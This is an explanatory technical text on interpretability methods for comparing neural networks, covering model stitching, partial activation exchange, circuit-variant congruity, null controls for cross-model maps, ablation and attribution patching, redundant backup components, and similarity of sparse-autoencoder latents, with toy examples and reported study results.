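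## Can one model's activity be used inside another?

Stitching runs part of one network on another's activity, whereas the measures described so far only compare recorded activity. It joins the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another. If the hybrid still performs the task, the second network can use what the first one computed. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced the method for image networks in 2015.

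### How stitching works

The network that supplies the early layers is the source, and the one that supplies the later layers is the receiver. The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze both networks, so that none of their weights can change.
2. Choose a layer in the source and a layer in the receiver.
3. Fit a map T that turns the source's activity at its layer into activity for the receiver's layer.
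4. For each test input, run the source up to its chosen layer, apply T, and run the receiver's remaining layers on the result.
5. Divide the hybrid's accuracy by the receiver's own accuracy.

If the receiver is right 90% of the time on its own and the hybrid is right 81% of the time, the relative accuracy is 0.9.

The map has to be simple, because a powerful one could solve the task by itself. Most researchers use an affine map, in which each output is a weighted sum of the source model's units plus a constant. They apply the same small map at every image position in image networks and at every token in transformers.

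There are two common ways to fit the map. Task loss matching adjusts T until the hybrid gives the right answers. Direct matching brings T's output as close as possible to the receiver's normal activity on the same input, without using the answers. Klabunde and colleagues point out that training a map takes more computation than calculating a similarity score, and that randomness in the training makes the result less stable. For an affine map, direct matching is an ordinary least-squares problem, which avoids this randomness.

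The three toy networks, A (x1, 3·x2), B (x1, 3·x1·x2) and C (x1·x2, 3·x2), each output their first unit. Stitching correctly shows that A is closer to B than to C, which no representational measure in the earlier comparison did. A's activity works unchanged in B's readout, so the relative accuracy is 1, although the CKA of A and B is only 0.01. C's readout uses x1·x2, and a weighted sum of x1 and x2 plus a constant has the right sign on at most three of the four inputs. This result depends on the map, because a map that can multiply two units together stitches A into C perfectly.

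### Usable information

Almudévar and Ortega proved that if the receiver's later layers make the best possible use of its activity, a perfect stitch exists exactly when the source's layer contains all the information about the task that the receiver's layer contains. The source's layer must already contain this information because a fixed map cannot create it.

A single stitch therefore tests only one direction. For example, a network can always turn an earlier layer into a later one, because its own weights do so, but the later layer may have lost details that no map can restore. Almudévar and Ortega stitch both ways and keep the lower result:

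S(1→2) = accuracy of the hybrid / accuracy of network 2

S(1, 2) = the smaller of S(1→2) and S(2→1)

If the ratio is 0.98 in one direction and 0.70 in the other, the score is 0.70.

Almudévar and Ortega also score representational similarity as the share of variance (R²) in one layer's activity that a map can reconstruct from the other layer's activity, again keeping the lower score of the two directions. Allowing more maps can raise this score but never lower it. Two layers may therefore look different when only rotations are allowed but the same when any affine map is allowed. They conclude that no universal similarity score exists and that researchers have to choose which maps to allow.

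They tested the theory on 58 trained image classifiers of 14 designs, which gave 12,459 pairs of layers. They compared networks only within the same type, fully connected or convolutional, and included no transformers or language models. They used three families of maps: rotations, rotations with an overall change of scale, and all affine maps.

Many pairs had quite different accuracy ratios in the two directions. For every pair, the reconstruction score rose with each larger family of maps, as the theory requires. On a data set whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups, layers almost always matched at least as well on the groups as on the classes.

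Representational similarity was sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity, in the sense of a high accuracy ratio. As the reconstruction score approached 1, so did the chance of an accuracy ratio above 0.95, but many pairs with low reconstruction scores also had high accuracy ratios. In the toy networks, for example, the best affine map from A to B recovers x1 exactly and x1·x2 not at all, so it reconstructs only a tenth of the variance in B's layer, yet B's output is always right.

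Sufficiency is guaranteed only when the reconstruction is perfect. The best affine map from A to C reconstructs 90% of the variance in C's layer but misses the one unit that C's output depends on. If the idle unit in both networks were 30 times as large as the other unit, instead of three times, the map would reconstruct 99.9% of the variance and still lose the output. Trained networks seem to do better than this, at least in Almudévar and Ortega's sample.

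They also compared the reconstruction score with older measures, this time only on fully connected networks and with rotations and scaling as the allowed maps. CKA tracked the score closely, with an R² of 0.937, compared with 0.912 for RSA and 0.650 for SVCCA. On the toy networks, the reconstruction score for these maps is 0.01 for A and B and 0.81 for A and C, so it ranks the pairs in the same order as CKA. CKA is therefore a good proxy for how well rotation and scaling can rebuild one layer from another, but it doesn't measure how well the receiver works afterwards.

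*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proves that kernel alignment, the quantity behind CKA, can bound the error after stitching. It also suggests stitching from an untrained network as a baseline, since any success there reflects what the map has learned.

### Maps that succeed for the wrong reason

Task loss matching rewards any activity that makes the receiver answer correctly, including activity the receiver never produces in normal use. An early sign of this problem came from *Model Stitching* (Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues, 2022), which found that layers far apart in small image networks could be stitched with unexpectedly high accuracy.

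Balogh and Jelasity, in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, ran two sanity checks on the method. Every layer should be most similar to itself within its own network, and to its counterpart in a network that differs only in its random seed. They trained ten ResNets and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and counted how often each method picked the right layer.

| Method | Same layer, one ResNet | Same layer, one transformer | Counterpart, two ResNets | Counterpart, two transformers |
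|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, scored by distance | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Random guessing would match the correct layer 12.5% of the time among the eight blocks of a ResNet and 8.3% of the time among the twelve blocks of a transformer. Every method did poorly at matching layers between transformers, but only task loss matching failed to rate a layer as most similar to itself.

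Balogh and Jelasity's ResNet results show what went wrong. When they fed the output of the eighth and last block back in after the first block, the relative accuracy was 1.00, as high as when they stitched the first block to itself. In the opposite direction it was 0.40. The last block's activity already separates the ten classes, so the map only has to encode the class in some form that the receiver's remaining layers preserve.

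To find out whether such activity was abnormal, they trained a detector for each layer to tell its normal activity from its activity on unrelated images, then ran the detector on the stitched activity. A score of 0.5 means the detector cannot separate stitched from normal activity, and 1 means it separates them completely. The score was 0.55 for the first block stitched to itself and 1.00 for the last block stitched in after the first. Most other pairs of layers also scored close to 1, even when the hybrid was highly accurate. Training had started from the direct-matching solution, which passes the within-network check, so training on the task pushed the activity away from normal.

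If a map trained for the task cannot make the stitched hybrid work, the receiver probably cannot use the source's activity through any map of that kind. For this reason, Balogh and Jelasity accept failure under task loss matching as evidence of difference.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) took the objection further in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*. They stitched together image classifiers with very different biases. They also stitched models trained for other tasks on other kinds of data into classifiers of digits and photographs, and found that even clustered random noise worked as a source.

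When each class has its own cluster of noise, the map only has to send each cluster to activity that the receiver labels correctly, which explains the noise result. By Almudévar and Ortega's definition, such noise holds the same information about the task as a trained layer. This doesn't affect their theorem, but knowing that two representations hold the same information about a task evidently tells us very little about where that information came from.

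### Matching the receiver's normal activity

One response is to use direct matching, as Balogh and Jelasity recommend. In their experiments, whenever direct matching gave high relative accuracy, the detector also classified the mapped activity as normal. Direct matching also did well on their versions of Ding and colleagues' tests. When it was scored by accuracy, its rank correlations with probe performance were 0.86 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.89 to 0.98 for specificity. CKA was about as specific but less sensitive, with correlations as low as 0.63. Results for Procrustes distance, which Ding and colleagues had recommended, ranged from no significant correlation to 0.99 on the specificity test.

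Direct matching has the opposite fault from task loss matching, because it penalises errors in activity that later layers ignore. In the stitch from A to B, all of its remaining error comes from the idle unit. Athanasiadis and colleagues designed functional latent alignment to reduce this problem. It compares the hybrid with the receiver at the stitched layer and at every later hidden layer:

loss = Σ c_l · ‖h̃_l − h_l‖ / ‖h_l‖

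Here h̃_l is the hybrid's activity at layer l, h_l is the receiver's own activity on the same input, and the weights c_l add up to 1. Direct matching uses only the first term. An error in a unit that the later layers ignore affects only that term.

Neither direct matching nor functional latent alignment removes the problem. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a source network on photographs with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. Without the pixel, this network did barely better than chance. They stitched it into a receiver, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier that had never learned to use the pixel. With every fitting method, including these two, the stitched network agreed closely with the receiver when the stitch was late in the network. This is probably because late layers group images by class. A map can send the source's "cat" group to the receiver's and produce quite normal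 activity, whatever clue the source used to form its groups.

A map can even use a clue that neither network has learned. When the images used for fitting contained coloured pixels that were new to both networks, all the standard methods made some use of the pixels.

Athanasiadis and colleagues therefore changed the images used to fit the map. They started with random noise and adjusted it until the source's layer responded almost exactly as it did to a particular photograph. The receiver may still respond very differently to the two images. They fitted the map on the synthetic images, with the receiver's own responses as the target, and then tested the hybrid on ordinary photographs. If the two networks ignore the same differences between images, agreement changes little, but otherwise the map learns the wrong targets and agreement falls.

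With this "invariance-aware" stitching, agreement for the pixel-trained source soon dropped to chance as the stitch moved deeper. It fell much less for a normally trained network with a different seed. Poor synthetic images could have caused the drop, so the team also fitted a map on the same images using the true labels as the target. Agreement then stayed high, which suggests the images were usable.

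The new method also changed an earlier conclusion. Stitching had suggested that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) were functionally similar to ordinary networks. Invariance-aware stitching showed differences between them, and pairs of resistant networks were more similar than any other pairs. But nobody has independently measured the true similarity in these cases. Athanasiadis and colleagues judge the method by whether it separates networks that ought to differ. They have tried it only on image classifiers.

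### Exchanging part of a layer

Stitching replaces the receiver's entire layer. The map only has to produce one workable pattern of activity for each answer, and it can use activity that has no effect in the source. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) exchanges only part of a layer and leaves the rest of the receiver's activity in place.

The method learns a rotation Q for each network, which expresses the layer's activity in new coordinates. The aim is to collect the information that drives behaviour in the first few coordinates and leave everything else in the others. The experimenter runs the two networks on different inputs, combines the first few coordinates from the source with the remaining ones from the receiver, and rotates the result back:

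h_new = Q_R⁻¹ · [ (I − D)·Q_R·h_R + D·Q_S·h_S ]

R stands for the receiver and S for the source. D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the exchanged coordinates and zeros for the rest. The receiver then continues its computation from h_new. With both networks frozen, training adjusts only the rotations until the receiver's behavior matches what is expected given the exchanged information. Training on exchanges in both directions and between two runs of the same network helps keep irrelevant activity out of the exchanged coordinates. The score is the accuracy on new exchanges in the direction where accuracy is lowest.

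Grant tested the method on counting. A network reads between 1 and 20 symbols followed by a trigger, then must give one response per symbol and stop. If the receiver has read three symbols and the source has read seven, a successful exchange makes the receiver give seven responses. Grant used gated recurrent units (GRUs), which update one hidden state after each symbol, and two-layer transformers. All the networks exceeded 99.99% accuracy on the task.

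Exchanges between GRUs trained from different seeds worked well, but those between the hidden states of GRUs and transformers worked poorly, even though CKA and RSA suggested considerable similarity. Earlier research found that a GRU carries a running count in its hidden state, while these transformers recompute the count from the previous symbols at each step, so a single transformer hidden state does not contain a count that the GRU could use. This result is good evidence for the method, because the networks behave the same way and there was separate evidence that their mechanisms differ.

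Exchanges between GRUs worked with as few as four of the 128 dimensions. But ordinary stitching was nearly perfect even when its map could pass on only two, which Grant attributes to the freedom of replacing a whole layer.

In another experiment, GRUs learned to give the number of symbols, its remainder after division by four, or its value rounded to the nearest multiple of three. Within each network, a single numeric variable could explain its behaviour. Exchanging that variable between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so the networks seem to represent number differently. Grant also fine-tuned copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on toxic or non-toxic text. For toxic models, exchanging activity worked better with other toxic models than with non-toxic ones. For non-toxic models, the type of partner made no significant difference.

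A successful exchange shows that two networks hold a variable in compatible form at one layer, but they may have computed it differently. Swapping the first units of toy networks A and C makes each network produce the output the other would have produced, because that unit already holds the final answer, even though A computes x1 and C computes x1·x2. Counting is a harder test because the receiving network has to keep using the number it was given. Grant acknowledges that the method cannot guarantee the exchanged coordinates contain only relevant activity.

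### Comparing families of variants

Sun and Toneva look for a shared mechanism without first working out what it is. They define an interpretation as a description of a network's algorithm at a chosen level of detail. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Nobody can list all of those networks, so Sun and Toneva sample them. They first need each network's circuit, the subset of components that carries out the task. Altering components outside the circuit produces variants that should still work in the same way. They then take two variants of one network and one variant of the other, and check whether the two from the same network have the more similar hidden layers. Similarity here means how well linear maps can turn one network's activity into the other's, in both directions. Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each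 network's side. If s is the number of comparisons in which the variants from the same network are at least as close, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

When the two families are indistinguishable, s is about half of the 2n comparisons, and congruity is close to 1. When variants of the same network are always closer, s is 2n and congruity is 0. For example, if they are closer in 180 of 200 comparisons, congruity is 0.2.

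This design handles idle units well. B differs from A only in an idle unit, so B is one of A's variants and the two networks belong to the same family.

Among the networks built from six hand-written algorithms, congruity was high between those with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it also reflected how closely the algorithms were related.

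Sun and Toneva then studied language models that complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Congruity averaged 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family and 0.13 between the two. It was higher than expected for two of the mixed pairs, and the reasons remain unclear.

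The theory behind the test gives bounds in both directions. Let D_int be the distance between the two families of implementations and D_rep the distance between the hidden layers. Then

D_int ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + D_rep + 2ω + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ

D_int ≥ (D_rep − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1).

Each κ measures how much the implementations of one interpretation vary. The δ terms measure how far the hidden layers are from being linearly interchangeable with the outputs, and Δ is an upper bound on how much the two networks' outputs differ. ω is the error in recovering the circuit's activity from the hidden layers, and L is an upper bound on how sharply the hidden layers can change when the circuit does.

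Similar hidden layers are therefore strong evidence of a shared interpretation only if all the other terms in the first bound are small. An interpretation as loose as "the network sorts the list" has many implementations, so κ is large and the bound is weak even when D_rep is zero.

The test also depends on identifying the circuit correctly. If a researcher leaves an important component out of the circuit, altering that component may change the mechanism that the variants are supposed to share. The variants also keep the original circuit's weights, so they cover only some of the possible implementations. A separately trained network could therefore look different even if it uses the same algorithm, though the high scores within the GPT-2 and Pythia families suggest that such networks don't always look different.

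### Testing a particular match

A researcher may want to make the more specific claim that a particular map W translates one model's activity into another's. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests the usual evidence for such claims by checking whether null controls, which are maps built to be wrong, also produce it.

The experiment used four pairs of layers from Pythia language models. For each pair, the researchers fitted a linear map on half of a set of texts and scored it on the other half. A map passed their descriptive criterion if either its R² or the CKA between the layers was above 0.5. They also tried five null controls on each pair. The scores below are medians over the four pairs.

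| Candidate | R² | CKA | Pairs in which the criterion accepted it | Correlation of transferred effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted map | 0.82 | 0.61 | 4 of 4 | 0.80 |
| Same map, randomly rotated | −0.96 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | −0.01 |
| Shuffled pairings | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Random target with the same covariance | −0.04 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.00 |
| Map fitted on disjoint text | 0.65 | 0.61 | 3 of 4 | 0.01 |
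| Untrained target model | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 |

The criterion accepted 12 of the 20 null cases. The random rotation ruined the map's predictions but left CKA unchanged, because CKA is computed from the two tables of activity and doesn't use the map. R² fell to about −0.96 because the rotated predictions were about as large as before but unrelated to the target, which made the squared error nearly twice the target's variance. Always predicting the target's average would have given an R² of about zero.

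CKA alone accounts for all 12 acceptances. A test using R² alone would have accepted only two of the 20 null cases. CKA measures how similar two layers are, so it was a mistake to treat it as evidence for one particular map between them. R² is not fully reliable either, since the map fitted on disjoint text had a median R² of 0.65 but transferred no effects.

The last column of the table comes from a direct test of the match. The researchers changed the first model's activity at one position in a text, passed the change through W, and added the result to the second model's activity at the same position. They then compared how the two models' predictions of the next token shifted. If W is a real translation, the shifts should be similar. After 480 interventions for each pair of layers, they accepted a map if the median correlation between the shifts was above 0.2. They accepted the fitted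 map in all four pairs and rejected all 20 null cases.

A repeat of the experiment used three pairs of layers from protein models. Of 15 null cases, 12 passed the descriptive criterion and none passed the intervention test. For the genuine maps, the transferred effects had a correlation of almost 1, although the median R² was only 0.47. A map can evidently miss about half of the variance in a layer and still carry nearly everything that matters for these predictions.

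The intervention test works only if the two models share a set of outputs, so it cannot compare an English language model with a chemistry model that has a different vocabulary. The researchers also chose the null controls, so a wrong map of a kind they did not include might pass.

The result also depends on how many positions the intervention changes at once. An earlier version of the study overwrote the activity at every position with one averaged vector. This pushed both models towards the same common words, and a control made from random tokens scored 0.70, against 0.39 for the genuine map. Changing one position at a time made this shared response small.

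## How is a component's influence measured and used as a weight?

A component's influence is how much the model's output changes when a researcher intervenes on that component alone. Measuring it shows which parts of a layer the model depends on, and a comparison between two models can then give those parts more weight. The measured influence depends on what replaces the component's activity, on the inputs and on how the researcher scores the output, so two careful measurements of the same component can disagree.

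### Removing and replacing activity

The simplest method is ablation. Zero ablation sets a component's activity to zero, and mean ablation sets it to the component's average over some data set. Activation patching replaces it with the component's activity on another input, usually one that differs from the original in one respect. For the sentences about John and Mary at the store, the other input may have "Sally" in place of the second "John", which makes the two original names about equally likely completions. Researchers call the task of completing these sentences indirect object identification, and they usually measure performance by the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names.

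Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of patching a component n as

I(n) = L(original prompt, with n's activity from the other prompt) − L(original prompt),

where L is the score. In toy network A, whose output is its first unit, x1, patching that unit from an input with the opposite x1 changes the output by 2. Patching the second unit never changes it.

Measuring influence this way takes a separate run of the model, called a forward pass, for each component on each pair of prompts. This takes little compute for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

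Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all replacement values on one scale, which they call the dose:

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

Here v is the replacement value, m is the midpoint between the component's activity on the two prompts, and Δ is its activity on the other prompt minus its activity on the original one. A dose of 1 leaves the component unchanged, 0 sets it to the midpoint, and −1 sets it to its activity on the other prompt, as activation patching does. Suppose a unit's activity is 3 on a true statement and 1 on a matching false one, and any change in that activity changes the output by the same amount. On the true statement, moving the unit to the midpoint lowers the output by 1, and patching lowers it by 2. Zero ablation, which is a dose of −2 in this example, lowers it by 3.

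This is a problem when comparing influence across networks. Suppose a second network adds 10 to the same unit, making its activity 13 or 11, and subtracts that 10 at the output. Both networks compute the same function on these inputs, and patching still lowers the output by 2, but zero ablation now lowers it by 13.

Zero ablation can also push activity outside its normal range, which may break the model even if the component is unimportant. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) repeat this warning in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. Ablation and patching can also have their largest effects in different places. In TabPFN, a transformer for tabular data, each layer has a head numbered 2. According to *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), ablating that head had the largest effect in layer 0, while patching it had the largest effect in layer 6.

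A component's measured influence also depends on the test inputs. If x1 is +1 on every test input, replacing the value of network A's first unit on one test input with its value on another changes nothing, even though the output depends only on that unit.

### Estimating influence from gradients

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed, avoids running the model once per component. It uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes as a component's activity changes slightly:

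estimated effect = (activity on the other prompt − activity on the original prompt) · gradient at the original activity.

A single backward pass, the same calculation used in training, gives the gradient for every component. Estimating every component's influence therefore takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, however many components there are.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to connections between components. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of changing only what component v receives from component u:

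estimated effect = (output of u on the other prompt − output of u on the original prompt) · gradient with respect to the input of v.

GPT-2 small has 32,491 such connections by Hanna and colleagues' count, so three passes replace more than 32,000.

The estimate assumes the score changes linearly. If the score is h² and patching moves h from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8, but the gradient at h = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. If the score is ReLU(h − 2), the true effect is 1, but the estimate is 0 because the gradient at h = 1 is 0. In a small model that completes Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the measured effects and were about twice as large as those effects.

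Kramár and colleagues traced many missed components to two causes. One is saturated attention, where a head already gives nearly all its attention to one position and the gradient is close to zero. The other is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1, but overestimating the effect through later layers by 10% gives a total of 0.1. For attention, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. To reduce cancellation, they repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution left out each time and average the sizes of the estimates, which takes one extra backward pass per layer.

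Hanna and colleagues average the gradient over several points between the two prompts, usually five. With five evenly spaced points, the estimate for ReLU(h − 2) rises from 0 to 0.8. Averaging also makes the KL divergence from the unaltered model usable as a score. Before any change, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and ordinary attribution patching gives every component an influence of zero.

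A second-order correction also takes account of how the gradient itself changes. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error of attribution patching as

error = ½·δᵀHδ + remainder,

where δ is the change in activity and H contains the second derivatives of the score. In the h² example, the correction is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which makes the estimate exactly right. Most of the error came from the response of the later layers. Correcting only for the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction.

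The table gives the average error on the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One second-order step | Five smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, indirect objects | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect objects | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, indirect objects | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |

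One large step overshoots badly in Pythia-410M, and on factual questions even five steps leave most of the error uncorrected. Five steps also take ten backward passes per component. Zhang and Wang therefore suggest correcting only the components where the second-order term is large relative to the estimate. In one test on GPT-2, this gave 97% of the improvement with 28% of the computation.

Exact measurements of a few components can also improve the estimates for the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that on a single prompt, many components' errors have the same sign. They patched a small sample exactly, took the median error and shifted all the other estimates by that amount. In Gemma-2-9B, this left 17% to 26% less error than using the same time to measure the components with the largest estimates exactly. Errors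 also recur from prompt to prompt, so corrections learned from earlier prompts removed 75% to 79% of the error in estimates of a component's average effect over many factual prompts.

### A weighted similarity score

Once each component has an influence, a comparison can use it as a weight. The score below illustrates the idea and is not a standard measure. Pair each component of one network with a component of the other, and let

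S = Σ wᵢsᵢ,

where sᵢ is how well the two components in pair i match, from 0 to 1, and wᵢ is the pair's share of the total influence. The weights add up to 1.

Toy network A has units (x1, 3·x2), B has (x1, 3·x1·x2) and C has (x1·x2, 3·x2). Each network outputs its first unit. For any two of these networks, sᵢ is the absolute correlation between the i-th pair of units over the four inputs.

| | A and B | A and C |
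|---|---|---|
| Match between first units | 1 | 0 |
| Match between second units | 0 | 1 |
| S with equal weights | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| S weighted by variance (0.1 and 0.9) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| S weighted by influence (1 and 0) | 1 | 0 |

Equal weights cannot separate the two pairs, and weighting by variance ranks them as CKA does. Only influence weighting agrees with the outputs.

The example is easy because the units are already paired and one of them has all the influence. In larger networks, errors in the measured influence become errors in the score. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, for instance, Zhang and Wang found an attention head that ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Suppose three pairs of components have true influences of 4, 4 and 2, and only the last two pairs match. S should be 0.6, but underestimating the first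 influence by the same factor raises it to 0.87.

Researchers must also choose whether to take the absolute value of a component's effect before or after averaging over prompts. A component that raises the score by 3 on half the prompts and lowers it by 3 on the rest has an average absolute effect of 3, but its average effect is zero, so averaging first would give it no weight.

Even with perfect measurements, S can miss large differences in how two networks use the same activity. Let u and v be independent and either +1 or −1, and suppose each network has one unit for u and one for v. The first network outputs 9u + v and the second outputs u + 9v. Both pairs of units match perfectly, so S is 1 whatever the influence weights are, yet the outputs have the same sign only half the time. S uses influence to weight mismatches between components, but doesn't include whether matching components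 have the same effect on the output. A measure that compares these effects can detect the difference.

### Components that cover for one another

Influence weighting can also fail when two components are redundant. Suppose a network computes y = sign(h1 + h2), where h1 and h2 are always equal and are either +1 or −1. Zeroing either unit leaves the output unchanged, because the other has the same sign. Both units therefore have zero influence, although together they determine the output. If other components have nonzero influence, they get all the weight. Otherwise, the weights are 0/0, which is undefined.

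Patching works better in this case because giving one unit the opposite value makes the sum zero. With three copies instead of two, patching one doesn't change the output either, because the other two outweigh it.

Trained models show a similar pattern. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examines the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where three attention heads write the correct name to the output. The model's preference for the correct name is 2.57 on the raw-score scale, and ablating all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight other heads, which earlier researchers had identified as backups, make up for the loss. Ablating the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

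Joint ablation is a partial remedy. Gong and colleagues first remove a chosen set of components and then measure how much the effect of ablating each remaining component grows:

growth of u = effect of ablating u after removing the set − effect of ablating u in the intact model.

In the two-unit example, ablating h2 has no effect at first. Once h1 is removed, ablating h2 takes the output from ±1 to 0, so the growth is positive. In GPT-2 small, ranking heads by growth separated the eight backups from the other heads with a score of 0.941, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that used only the intact model scored 0.665. When the team instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, growth's score fell to about 0.40.

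A dormant backup and an irrelevant component can provably have the same activity, gradient and single-ablation effect in the intact model. Better gradient estimates cannot distinguish the two in that case, because even the exact measurements are the same. Joint ablation can distinguish them only if someone already knows which components to remove first.

Shapley values need no such starting set. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists them among the methods for attributing a model's behaviour to its parts. A component's Shapley value is the change in the score when it is added back, averaged over every order of adding the components. In the example, if a correct answer scores 1 and no answer scores 0, whichever unit is added first raises the score by 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has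 a Shapley value of one half. The exact calculation covers every subset of the components. Twenty components have more than a million subsets, so larger models require approximations.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on when another component fails. They argue that many of these components constantly counteract an upstream component, and that ablating the upstream component only stops this opposition. In a simplified case, one component adds 10 to the correct answer's score and a later one responds by subtracting 6, which leaves 4. Ablating the first removes both contributions and lowers the score by only 4, while ablating the second raises it by 6. Weights based on absolute effects would therefore give the opposing component more weight than the one that produces the answer.

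Ahmad and colleagues tested whether later components switch on in response to a change in earlier neurons or oppose it steadily. They studied how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for a little over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The team gradually varied the strength of an intervention on those neurons and measured the contribution of later components. If a component switches on, its contribution should stay flat and then rise, whereas steady opposition should give a straight line. Of 81 later components, 68 had a reliable slope, and 52 of those opposed the earlier neurons. Lines fitted at three intervention strengths predicted the response at two intermediate strengths with a typical error of 9% of the response's range.

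The straight lines are good evidence against a switch in these components, at least between the two natural activity levels. Beyond a full swap, the response levels off. The team also chose components whose output directions favour or suppress words about truth, so the share that opposes the upstream neurons may differ among other components. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, seven of the ten heads they could test followed a line, all with opposing slopes.

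### Direct contribution and influence

Some tools measure how much a component adds directly to the output, without intervening. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compares this measure with patching in two reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training to steer it towards answers that people prefer. A reward model computes the reward as a weighted sum of its final hidden activity, which is itself the sum of what every attention and feedforward block has added. The reward therefore splits into one term per block, which Nadaf calls the block's attribution. Unlike attribution patching, this method uses no gradients.

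Nadaf then patched each of the 64 blocks of the reward model Skywork, using one pair of answers that differed in helpfulness. The top three blocks by each method had nothing in common. (Layers run from 0 to 31, and the numbers are in units of reward.)

| Rank | By direct attribution | By patching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Feedforward, layer 31 (5.60) | Feedforward, layer 0 (30.31) |
| 2 | Feedforward, layer 30 (1.90) | Feedforward, layer 1 (11.53) |
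| 3 | Feedforward, layer 29 (0.91) | Attention, layer 0 (6.09) |

The rank correlation between the two methods averaged −0.26 in Skywork and −0.03 in the other model, ArmoRM. Each average covers only three pairs of answers, one for each quality tested. The exact values therefore mean little, but the lack of agreement is still notable.

Early blocks add little to the reward directly, but their output feeds into every later block. Nadaf attributes the small effects of patching late blocks to redundancy, since other paths can compensate. This explanation is less convincing for the feedforward block in layer 31, because only a normalisation step follows it. That block may add about the same amount to the reward for both answers, so that swapping its activity changes little.

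Weights from direct attribution would make a comparison of two reward models depend almost entirely on their last layers, while weights from patching would make it depend more on earlier ones. Direct attribution is tempting because it takes about 10 seconds per pair of answers on an 8-billion-parameter model, compared with about 30 minutes for patching every block.

### When do two SAE latents count as the same feature?

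Neurons are often poor components to compare, since one neuron may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of learned features, few of them active at once:

activity ≈ Σ h_j(x)·d_j + b.

Each pair (h_j, d_j) is a latent, where h_j(x) is how active the latent is on input x and d_j is the direction it adds to the layer. Two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starting points learn partly different latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) gives the most developed treatment of how to compare them. It defines three similarities between latent j of one SAE and latent k of the other.

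Decoder similarity compares the directions. With both vectors scaled to length 1, it is d_j·d_k.

Activation similarity compares when the latents are active:

ρ = E[h_j h_k] / √(E[h_j²]·E[h_k²]),

where E is the average over inputs. It runs from 0 to 1, because h is never negative.

Causal similarity compares effects. Let e_j(x) be the change in the model's outputs when someone removes latent j's contribution on input x. Then

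causal similarity = E[e_j·e_k] / √(E‖e_j‖²·E‖e_k‖²).

Two latents can point in the same direction and never be active together, or point in perpendicular directions and always be active together. Decoder similarity therefore puts no limit on activation similarity, or the reverse. Causal similarity depends on both if the rest of the network acts linearly. Removing latent j then changes the output by −h_j(x)·Jd_j, where the matrix J describes what the later layers do. Putting this into the formula gives

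causal similarity = ρ × cosine of the angle between Jd_j and Jd_k.

For example, if ρ is 0.8 and the cosine is 0.5, the causal similarity is 0.4. Its magnitude can never exceed that of the activation similarity. The cosine compares the decoder directions after J has been applied to them. Suppose a layer has two units and the output is their sum. A latent that writes to the first unit and one that writes to the second have a decoder similarity of 0, but they affect the output in the same way, so their causal similarity equals ρ.

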